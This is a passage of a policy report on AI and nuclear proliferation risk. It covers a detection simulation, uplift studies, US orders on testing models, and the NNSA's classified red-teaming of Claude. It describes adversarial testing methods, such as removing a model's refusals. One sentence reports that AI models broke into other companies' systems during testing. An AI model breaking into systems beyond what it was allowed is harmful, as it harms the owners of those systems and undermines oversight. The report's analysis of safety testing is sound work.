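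The comparison isn't quite fair, because a terrorist group would be much more likely to use its weapon, while a state may keep one for decades to deter its neighbours. The formula may also understate the added probability for a state, since AI might help its engineers produce material and so raise *m* as well. Still, the added probability may well be greatest for states, against which a company's safeguards are weakest. The safeguards are more useful against terrorist groups, but the difficulty of getting material already keeps the probability low for them.

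This doesn't defeat the argument. An attack on a city could kill a hundred thousand people or more, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of that many deaths is an expected five deaths. That is enough to justify a filter that costs little to run and rarely affects other users, but it would be a poor reason to forbid the public release of a model that is useful to millions of people. The case for any restriction depends on numbers that nobody has, and the most careful public attempt to estimate some of them is a simulation.

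### Allison and Herzog's simulation

Allison and Herzog treat proliferation as a race between concealing weapons programmes and detecting them. Proliferation-enabling technologies make a weapon easier to build or a programme easier to conceal. These include language models, 3D printing, fast computers and design software. Detection-enhancing technologies include better satellites and sensors, and AI that searches images or trade records for signs of a secret programme. AI's two roles here, as an aid to proliferation and to detection, closely match the two that DOE's budget requests separate with the word "alternatively".

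They give each side a score. At time *t*, in years from 2025, *P*(*t*) measures the enabling technologies and *D*(*t*) the detecting ones, and the difference is what they call the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

A positive value favours the state that is hiding a programme. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, because most specialists think detection is comfortably ahead today. From there *P* follows an S-shaped curve:

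*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

It climbs quickly, then levels off towards 120, a limit representing the physical difficulty of producing material. AI affects the growth rate *g*. Detection, *D*, improves in jumps, because governments have mostly invested in it after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Ordinarily, *D* gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot", a crash programme of investment, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

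The index then determines the chance that inspectors or intelligence agencies discover a programme:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + *e*^(*κ* · RAI))

*κ* is 0.4, or 0.6 with the moonshot. Detection is nearly certain when the index is strongly negative, and its probability never falls below 10 per cent. The model also assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every twenty years. Allison and Herzog reached this figure by giving each of ten technically advanced states a 0.5 per cent chance of making an attempt each year. They found it roughly consistent with the secret programmes uncovered since 1991, though that check omits any programmes that nobody uncovered. Some runs add opportunism, meaning that more states are tempted once enabling technology is far enough ahead, and the rate of attempts can rise up to fourfold.

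Multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection, and adding up over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts:

| Growth of enabling technology | Doubling time | Ordinary detection | Detection moonshot | Ordinary detection, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
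| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts is *R*, the probability of at least one is 1 − *e*^(−*R*). With ordinary detection and no opportunism, this probability is 16 per cent in the slowest case and 33 per cent in the fastest. Opportunism raises the fastest case to 76 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection can contain the risk if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they expect detection to help less than controlling the technology itself, including model weights, and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

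The conclusions follow from the assumptions, but they depend almost entirely on a few of them. At 0.05 attempts a year, there would be half an attempt on average over ten years, and since at least a tenth of attempts are always detected, the result can't exceed 0.45 unless states become opportunistic. The 0.40 for transformative AI reflects only the assumed growth, which soon raises *P* above *D*, after which most attempts succeed. The jump to 1.44 comes from the assumed rise in attempts, and the paper acknowledges that those settings were chosen for plausibility rather than based on precedent. The paper also says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but this looks like a mistake, because its own formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent.

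A more basic difficulty is what *P* measures. The 25-month doubling time matches the traditional pace of computer chips and the interval between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o3. Neither measures how much a model helps with nuclear weapons, let alone with hiding an enrichment plant. The score also combines these two kinds of help, although Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors watch for the production of material because the final assembly of a weapon is already hard to detect. A model that improved a state's weapon design but did not help it produce material might barely change the odds of discovery.

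The paper presents the index as a way to compare policies under stated assumptions, not as a predictive tool. It is useful for that purpose, particularly in showing why detection that improves only after a crisis may come too late. The index covers states but not terrorist groups, and it doesn't measure any AI model's uplift. The growth of AI's contribution is an assumption of the simulation, so the results can't be evidence that the contribution is large.

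### What anyone has measured

Public measurements of nuclear uplift are very scarce. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes workshops that the forum, an industry body of AI developers, held in 2025 with a disarmament centre in Vienna. Experts there discussed whether frontier AI could give malicious people help they couldn't get elsewhere, but they didn't measure this, and their subject was the security of civilian nuclear materials and facilities.

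*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study with a nuclear part. The researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited people who had taken no more than two courses in nuclear science. One group of 46 planned with an unreleased frontier model from the start. A second group of 44 had only the internet, and a third group of 45 planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

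An improvement counted as "material" uplift only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared in the comparisons of both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the developers changed the model's training and filters until it no longer exceeded the thresholds. The nuclear plans didn't meet it, although reviewers rated 26 per cent of the model-assisted ones as showing instruction at an expert's level or above. Expert-sounding help evidently doesn't always leave a person with a better plan than a search engine would, which is a good reason to measure uplift against a control group rather than judge it from transcripts.

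The result is some evidence against large uplift for novices on the task they were given, which was smuggling. Participants played a black-market dealer with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border. They never had to design a weapon or produce anything. They only made plans, so the scores are specialists' guesses about what would have worked. The standard was so strict that a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted, and physicists working for a state might have got more from the same model than people who had taken two courses.

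No public study appears to have measured whether an AI model helps anyone design a nuclear weapon or make the material for one, probably partly because the information needed to check a model's answers is secret. The NNSA's specialists could at least ask Claude about these subjects, but Anthropic did not disclose their findings when it announced the tests.

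## Presidential orders on testing AI models for nuclear risk, 2023 to 2026

When the NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, President Joe Biden had already instructed DOE to find ways of checking AI models for nuclear dangers. He made those instructions much more detailed in October 2024. Donald Trump withdrew them in two steps, in January 2025 and June 2026, and his own system for testing frontier models covers only their cyber capabilities. The NNSA may still test models for nuclear risk, but no public presidential order now requires it to.

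### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an order on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. He gave DOE 270 days, until late July 2024, to plan tools and test facilities for evaluating AI models. The tools had to show, among other things, whether a model's answers could pose a nuclear or proliferation threat, and DOE had to develop guardrails against such answers. Biden did not specify whether the testers could use Restricted Data or who would see their results.

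He also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers of the very largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The companies ran these tests themselves, and a company without staff with security clearances couldn't grade the most important nuclear answers. It could therefore comply fully and still tell the government very little about nuclear risk.

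Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This also ended the reporting duty. Biden's detailed instructions on testing AI models for nuclear risk were in a separate document, which stayed in force for another sixteen months.

### The 2024 memorandum

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing of frontier models among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the developers' main point of contact. It was to lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for the risk that models might act harmfully on their own. The memorandum expressly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's tests and assigned that testing to DOE,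 acting mainly through the NNSA. It assigned classified testing for cyber risks to the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency unrelated to the NNSA.

The institute could presumably have written a respectable unclassified test on viruses with help from university biologists. On nuclear weapons it would have had the same problem as an AI company, because the answer key is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), issued the day after the memorandum, confirmed that the NNSA would lead nuclear and radiological testing "on behalf of the U.S. government". (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.)

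DOE had three deadlines:

| Time allowed | Date due | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop the ability to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risk |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Use that ability to complete first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it at a suitable classification level |
| 270 days, then at least yearly | 21 July 2025 | Send the president an assessment of the past year's tests |

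Biden left office before the first of these deadlines, so the Trump administration was responsible for meeting them. DOE sent its assessments to the president and did not release them to the public.

Speed was important because each new model needs its own test. The 30 days for testing began only once the NNSA had the model on a suitable system, so they didn't include any time the company and the government spent negotiating over access. If a company never handed over a model, the 30 days never began.

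Biden wanted DOE to be able to run classified and unclassified tests, using both Restricted Data and classified information about threats. Testers can check a model's answers against the Restricted Data, and the threat information can show them what real groups and governments have been trying to learn, so they don't have to guess what to ask. Unclassified tests can't probe as deeply, but the NNSA can share them with a developer, who can repeat them on each new version of a model. One sensible approach would be to screen many models with unclassified tests and run classified tests only on those that do well.

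DOE also had to create automated evaluations, in which a program gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores the replies. Giving several models the same questions shows whether the newest one answers more of them correctly than the last. The memorandum required regular updates to the questions. Updates are necessary because models improve until they answer nearly all the questions correctly, and the test then no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. A program limited to fixed questions also can't follow up on an unexpected reply.

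For that reason the memorandum called for an interface that people could use to red-team models. A weapon designer needs to talk to the model inside a secure system, because secret questions can't be typed into a company's website and even an unclassified question might reveal what the government considers important.

The model therefore has to be moved into that system, and DOE had to set up the "technical and legal tooling" for doing this quickly and securely. A proprietary model's weights are among its developer's most valuable property, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters, so the company will want a contract that limits what the government may do with them. The government has to make sure that the files don't carry malicious software into a classified network. DOE also had to set up tooling for moving open-weight models and the government's own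 models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, so DOE can test those models without the developer's cooperation.

The first evaluations had to cover models as released and, where appropriate, after "fine-tuning or other modifications that could enhance performance". Fine-tuning is further training on selected material. Testing the released version shows what an ordinary customer could get from it, while testing a modified version comes closer to showing what a state could get if it downloaded or stole the weights. Comparing the two also helps address Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a model which reveals nothing dangerous may simply lack dangerous knowledge. If testers train away a model's refusals and it still gives wrong answers, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it starts giving right answers, the refusals had been blocking some of them.

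In its yearly assessment, DOE had to summarise the findings, recommend any corrective action and state whether its testing methods were good enough. The statement on methods is unusual and useful, because officials who read that a model passed have no other way to know how hard the test was. The corrective action could include conditions to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Biden's lawyers evidently thought a model might disclose such data, a possibility Princeton CITP later wrote about. But DOE could only recommend these conditions to the president, and the memorandum gave it no new power over developers.

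DOE also had to share test results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as classification allowed. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the agency was to tell the developer mainly through the institute. This would spare companies from dealing with several agencies at once, though on nuclear matters the institute could pass on only what the NNSA chose to release to it.

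In the memorandum, Biden also told DOE, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI might affect decisions to declassify documents, since AI systems had already extracted information from redacted and anonymised data. The reports on the Nth Country Experiment, for example, are partly blacked out, and officials in the 1990s had to judge what a human reader might infer from the remaining text. An AI model that can compare that text with thousands of other documents might infer more.

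The memorandum's section on testing imposed duties only on government agencies. Testing was voluntary for developers, whether or not it was classified.

### What remains of the nuclear mandate

The Trump administration remained interested in evaluating AI models for nuclear risk for at least its first year. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) records that the administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan included nuclear weapons among the risks that frontier models might pose and recommended that the government evaluate models in partnership with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, was to lead this work with agencies that had the relevant expertise.

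The plan gave CAISI the lead on national security risks in general, whereas Biden had excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work. This formal change probably made little difference in practice, because CAISI has no weapon designers and would have to turn to the NNSA. The plan also only made recommendations, while the 2024 memorandum was still in force. DOE continued to describe itself as the lead. On its web page *AI*, still online in March 2026, it attributes the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk to the department, "via NNSA".

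Trump ended the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence use faster, "rescinds and replaces" it and its associated guidance. In the fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House explained the decision by criticizing "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint concerns testing models for nuclear risk, so the administration may well have dropped the nuclear section only because it was part of a document they disliked for other reasons.

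The public text of the replacement memorandum doesn't contain the word "nuclear". Among other things, it requires the Secretary of Energy to help plan secure computing facilities with an AI test range, set up exchanges of data and models between secure networks, and help develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-teaming. These arrangements could be useful for testing a model's knowledge of weapons. But the partnerships are meant to protect American AI from theft and attack, and most of the memorandum's other provisions on testing concern the reliability and security of systems the government uses.

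Trump also ordered a classified annex, due in early September 2026. It may assign the NNSA to test AI models for nuclear risk, but outsiders can't know whether it does. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, but he put the nuclear tasks in the public part, where Congress and the companies could see which agency was responsible and what it had to do.

The rescission ended DOE's formal lead role, its deadlines and its yearly report to the president. DOE keeps its powers under the Atomic Energy Act, and the new memorandum doesn't change agencies' statutory authority. The NNSA was already testing Claude six months before Biden signed the older memorandum, so it evidently doesn't need a memorandum to work with a willing developer. But officials can more easily postpone work that nobody has ordered, and they no longer have a published duty to report to the president on the tests' quality.

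One clause in the new memorandum could affect which models the NNSA can test. Trump told agencies to end contracts for national security systems with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for instance by keeping the ability to disable a system that the military relies on. The head of an agency can make an exception for up to a year, on grounds that include "test and evaluation arrangements". Nuclear specialists may still need to examine a model from a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, such as Anthropic, whose products Trump ordered agencies to stop using earlier in 2026.

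The NNSA's budget requests are better public evidence that the work continues, because their listed priorities still include experts to evaluate frontier models. The money comes under the Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account, most likely from the line for nuclear counterterrorism and incident response, which supports the office that Wendin Smith headed in 2024.

That budget line also pays for emergency teams, and its total doesn't show how much goes to testing AI models, so the requested increase may not be for testing. The agency also can't spend the increase unless Congress appropriates it. DOE's earlier request, for 2025, did seek more money for red-teaming, which shows that officials wanted to pay for this work before the 2024 memorandum told them to do it.

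### Executive Order 14409 and cyber capabilities

Three days before he ended the 2024 memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a classified benchmark to test what AI models can do in cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

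The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a company ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the company can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

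Both presidents set a 30-day period, but for different purposes. Under Biden, DOE had 30 days after receiving a model, which might already be on sale, to finish its first evaluations. Under Trump, the government gets a model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. Early access is much more useful for preventing misuse, because the developer can still add safeguards before the public can use the model.

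The order doesn't name the Secretary of Energy, and its benchmark doesn't measure anything about nuclear weapons. The order wouldn't cover a model that was excellent at weapon physics but poor at hacking. Such a model is unlikely, because general improvements tend to help with both, so the cyber threshold may cover most of the models that the NNSA would want to examine. The agencies in charge may also coordinate with others "as appropriate", and a developer could agree to let the NNSA examine its model during the same 30 days, but the order doesn't require either.

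The focus on cyber capabilities is understandable because, by early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during testing. Nobody has published comparable evidence about nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security, which means protecting computer systems and AI itself from attack.

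It also describes the main argument for the order, which is that early access gives agencies time to find dangerous uses and weaknesses before release, without requiring every developer to apply for a licence. There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark as well. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which methods of attack the NSA knows about.

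The administration kept the finished framework from the public, as well as the benchmark. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that officials presented the framework to leading AI companies at the White House in early August and did not plan to publish it. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". "National-security risk" could include nuclear risk, though the order bases the designation on cyber capabilities.

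Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This would be a serious gap in preventing nuclear proliferation, since these are the models a state weapon programme could most easily use. DOE can test them after release, but by then it is too late to withhold anything.

Groups that seldom agree have criticised the secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has 28 signatories, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but want the standards, requirements and structure of the review made public. They also fear that a framework known only to the largest companies will entrench them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the arrangement was a "de facto licensing regime".

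The NSA's role is also disputed. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which private organisations run for the government, check the evaluation standards. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

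Some of this criticism would also apply to the NNSA, since it writes its own tests for nuclear risk and grades the answers. The proposed remedy might be easier to apply at the NNSA. Los Alamos and Livermore are federally funded research centres with cleared staff, and they already check each other's assessments of the US stockpile. One could write a test and the other review it without any Restricted Data leaving the system.

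Nuclear test questions have to stay secret, probably more so than cyber ones. Biden still published the testing procedure in his memorandum, including which agency runs the tests, how long it has and who receives the results. The administration would therefore have trouble arguing that national security prevents it from publishing the same facts about its cyber reviews.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. In the same analysis, it mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may feel pressure to agree to a voluntary review because they know the government has used stronger measures.

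### The September 2026 accord and proposed laws

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to monitor their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The word "like" shows that these areas are only examples, so the accord doesn't exclude nuclear threats. But officials and companies usually mention nuclear weapons together with chemical and biological ones, and because the accord doesn't name them, it gives developers no particular reason to spend money on nuclear tests.

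The companies also promised internal checks, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. For nuclear risk, an ordinary auditing firm can check that a company's filter is running and that the model refuses certain requests, but it would need Restricted Data to check whether the filter catches the right things. The auditor would therefore have to be the NNSA, one of its laboratories or a contractor with the necessary clearances.

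Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such commitments can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that didn't sign. Trump issued Executive Order 14434 on the same day, which mainly tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and places no obligations on private parties.

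Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at DOE before release. Of the proposals so far, this comes closest to restoring the department's formal role. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, refers to a model's "catastrophic risks", which in ordinary usage would include help with a nuclear weapon. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

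The Atomic Energy Act still binds companies and individuals. It punishes the disclosure of nuclear secrets but doesn't require anyone to test a model for them. Unless Congress passes a law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that keeps its model's weights private can decline NNSA testing.

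## The NNSA's tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

The NNSA tested Claude with Anthropic's consent, on a computer system approved for Top Secret information, the highest of the three US classification levels.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to later models

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of its work with the NNSA. In a February 2025 announcement, it put the first evaluation in April 2024, which matches what it told Axios. But the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the document that describes the models' tests and safeguards, refers to a formal partnership with the NNSA "since February 2024", and several later system cards repeat that date. Both dates can be right if the two sides made their agreement in February and needed two months to get a model onto a classified network. That seems the most likely explanation, although Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that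 the two had "partnered" in April.

The NNSA began with Claude 3 Sonnet, the second most capable of the three models Anthropic released in March 2024. Axios reported that Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon runs separate data centres for US government work up to the Top Secret level. Because agencies already used this classified cloud, the NNSA didn't have to build and approve a new system for one experiment.

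Anthropic disclosed the tests in November 2024. The pilot programme was to run until February 2025, which let the NNSA also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model from June. Anthropic said it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. A week before the disclosure, it had announced a partnership with Amazon and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Experience on a Top Secret network helps to sell a model to such customers. This commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone other than Anthropic, though it doesn't suggest that the tests were poor.

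The NNSA was apparently interested in more than misuse. Anthropic said the tests were meant to find out how language models "may contribute to or help to address" nuclear security risks, so the testers may also have considered whether Claude could be useful to them. In early 2025, scientists at several DOE laboratories tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on research problems from their own fields at an event called the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. Anthropic presented the event as going beyond security testing, so it should not be counted as another nuclear red-teaming exercise.

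The partnership survived the change of president, though Axios had wondered whether it would. By August 2025, NNSA staff had red-teamed Claude for a year and were still evaluating it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), that year of testing also gave the NNSA its list of risk indicators. The only red-teamed models named in these accounts are Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

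### How the arrangement works

The testers can't send classified questions to Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic and the NNSA put a copy of Claude inside the Top Secret cloud. Both the questions and the replies stay there.

Cleared staff then act as adversaries. They can put a secret fact into a question and see whether Claude builds on it. They can also tell when a reply that an outside physicist would take for a guess is correct, and when a fluent, alarming reply is wrong and would waste a weapon programme's time. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the testers use Restricted Data in this way, but doing so is the obvious reason to work at that level of classification.

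The last step is to tell Anthropic something useful without confirming any secret answer. Anthropic says the NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance", but neither term has a public definition. If the NNSA reported that Claude gave worrying help in 12 of 200 test conversations (invented numbers), Anthropic would learn that Claude had a problem, but not which conversations were involved or what Claude got right in them. A total for only three conversations would be riskier to share, especially if the company could guess the questions. Guidance might name a broad subject on which Claude should be more careful.

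The result is an uneven division of information:

| Information | NNSA testers | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified questions and correct answers | Yes | No | No |
| Claude's replies in the classified tests | Yes | Presumably not | No |
| Test results | In full | High-level metrics and guidance | None |
| How Anthropic trained Claude | What Anthropic tells them | Yes | In outline |
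| Conversations of Claude's users | No | Yes, within its privacy rules | No |

Anthropic has confirmed that the NNSA had to protect classified information and that Anthropic had to protect user data. The other entries follow from the classification rules or from how AI companies usually guard their methods.

The NNSA can therefore find out what Claude would tell a skilled questioner, but it can't see what the public asks. Anthropic can search its users' conversations for suspicious ones, but it often doesn't know whether Claude's technical replies in them were correct. Anthropic may also tell the agency more than the agency tells it. Anthropic leaves some of its results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of its system cards because they are sensitive, but it shares the complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-release testing partners. It doesn't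 say whether the NNSA is among them.

### What the feedback is worth to a developer

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. They can consider the NNSA's feedback, among other things, but the agency has no veto, so a model's release does not show that the NNSA approved of it.

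A bad result would be difficult to act on. When Claude fails a biology test, Anthropic's staff can look for the cause, such as a gap in its knowledge or a weakness in long chains of reasoning. They aren't allowed to read its replies in the nuclear tests, so they can't trace a bad score to particular replies. They could train Claude to refuse more nuclear questions, filter its replies, or remove some documents from the next model's training data. Each change would also affect harmless uses, and Anthropic would have to send the model back to the NNSA to learn whether the change had worked.

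A good result has a different problem, since it depends on how hard the testers tried and what they were given. For its biology tests, Anthropic often uses a "helpful-only" version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model knows. It also gives the model search and research tools in tests of knowledge. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said which version of Claude went into the Top Secret cloud. A model on an isolated network presumably couldn't search the public internet, so a test there might underestimate what a customer could get from the same model with web search. The NNSA could have corrected for this by loading public documents onto the system, but nobody outside knows whether it did.

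Timing also limits the value of the feedback. Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale when the NNSA began testing it, and the same was probably true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic could therefore have responded to a serious finding only after release. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute for tests before public release. The published accounts of the NNSA's work contain no such commitment.

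### The nuclear passages in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic published cards for at least six models between May 2025 and February 2026. Most contain the same short passage on nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic runs no such evaluations itself, relies on its partnership with the NNSA, does not publish the results, and uses them to develop safeguards with the agency. The differences are mostly in the surrounding text:

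| Model | Card published | Nuclear passage | Relevant statement elsewhere in the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Yes | Models "significantly far away" from substantial help to state programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No new pre-release tests with government partners |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | No red-teaming by outside experts for this model |
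| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | Models still "significantly far away" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes | Models "short of" the threshold |

In the repeated passage, Anthropic describes a standing partnership with the NNSA to evaluate "our AI models". It doesn't state whether the agency had seen the model in question or when, so the passage doesn't establish that the NNSA had tested each of these models.

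The gap is clearest for two models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the company left out red-teaming by outside experts and relied on automated tests comparing the model with earlier ones. The automated tests it lists are all about biology. Either the NNSA had not tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, or Anthropic was not counting the NNSA among the outside experts. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports only biological results for Opus 4.1 under the CBRN heading and refers readers to the third-party assessments of Opus 4, because the new model was only slightly more capable. That is a reasonable way to save effort on a small update, but the Opus 4 card contains no result on nuclear risk.

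The statements about state programmes need similar care. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and its CBRN threshold for the fourth level is the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, for instance with a new weapon design. AI may also add most to the probability of a nuclear weapon when it helps a state. Anthropic's wording changed from "significantly far away" in the card for Opus 4.5 to "short of" in the card for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't show whether Claude had become better at nuclear weapon design, because the evidence given in the later card is biological. The model did so well on the automated biology tests that they could no longer rule out dangerous abilities, so the company relied instead on trials with human participants and on expert opinion. The judgement formally covers nuclear weapons too, but for that part the reader has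 to trust feedback that Anthropic can't publish.

Anthropic's definition of success is also unusual because it compares what a person can achieve using Claude with what that person could have achieved using the tools of 2023, when the company first published its policy. As other AI models improve, this comparison will tend to give a higher figure for uplift than a comparison with all the tools currently available. It is also more cautious, because a developer using it can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous competitor. Whether the NNSA uses the same baseline is unknown.

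The label "CBRN" can mislead people who compare companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with a "high level of detail" and more than ten CBRN evaluations of Opus 4, but none of the tests it lists is nuclear. The rating is fair because the institute was assessing biological and chemical testing, but it does not cover nuclear tests.

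By October 2026, Anthropic had switched to thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. The summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub use these thresholds and don't mention nuclear tests (Anthropic, 2026). The summaries are selections from longer system cards, so the omission doesn't show that nuclear testing had stopped. The government's ban on Anthropic's products earlier that year is a better reason to ask whether it had.

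### Secrecy and outside judgement

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have published a score, a pass mark or a count of dangerous replies for any model. Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since the questions and marked replies could reveal secrets. Publishing even the total number of dangerous replies is risky, because a weapon programme would learn from a high count which model it could buy for help.

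The NNSA and Anthropic went on to build a safeguard together, but outsiders can infer very little from that. The testers might have found dangerous replies, or they might only have expected a later model to give some. The risk indicators don't settle this either, since they describe worrying conversations, and a conversation can be worrying because of what the user wants, even if Claude's replies are useless. The tests therefore can't yet help to decide between Heidy Khlaaf, who doubts that Claude has any knowledge worth protecting, and those who think it might.

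Anthropic's biology results include details that readers don't have for the nuclear tests. For Opus 4, the company gave small groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold below which it would consider the risk acceptable, but it decided that the result was too close to that threshold and released the model with stricter safeguards. A critic can object that the groups had only eight to ten people, that a written plan is not a weapon, or that 2.8 is the wrong threshold, but nobody can make equivalent objections about the nuclear tests.

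The NNSA or Anthropic could publish much about the tests without revealing anything about weapons. Either could name the models tested, give the dates of the tests and of each model's release, and state how many days the testers spent, whether they had a version without safeguards, and whether Anthropic changed a model as a result. Anthropic has already disclosed similar details in biology, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests Claude for the government. In the card for Opus 4.5, it reported that the center had the model for one week and spent at least two or three days red-teaming it. The same two facts about an NNSA test would let outsiders judge how serious the test was.

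## The classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built

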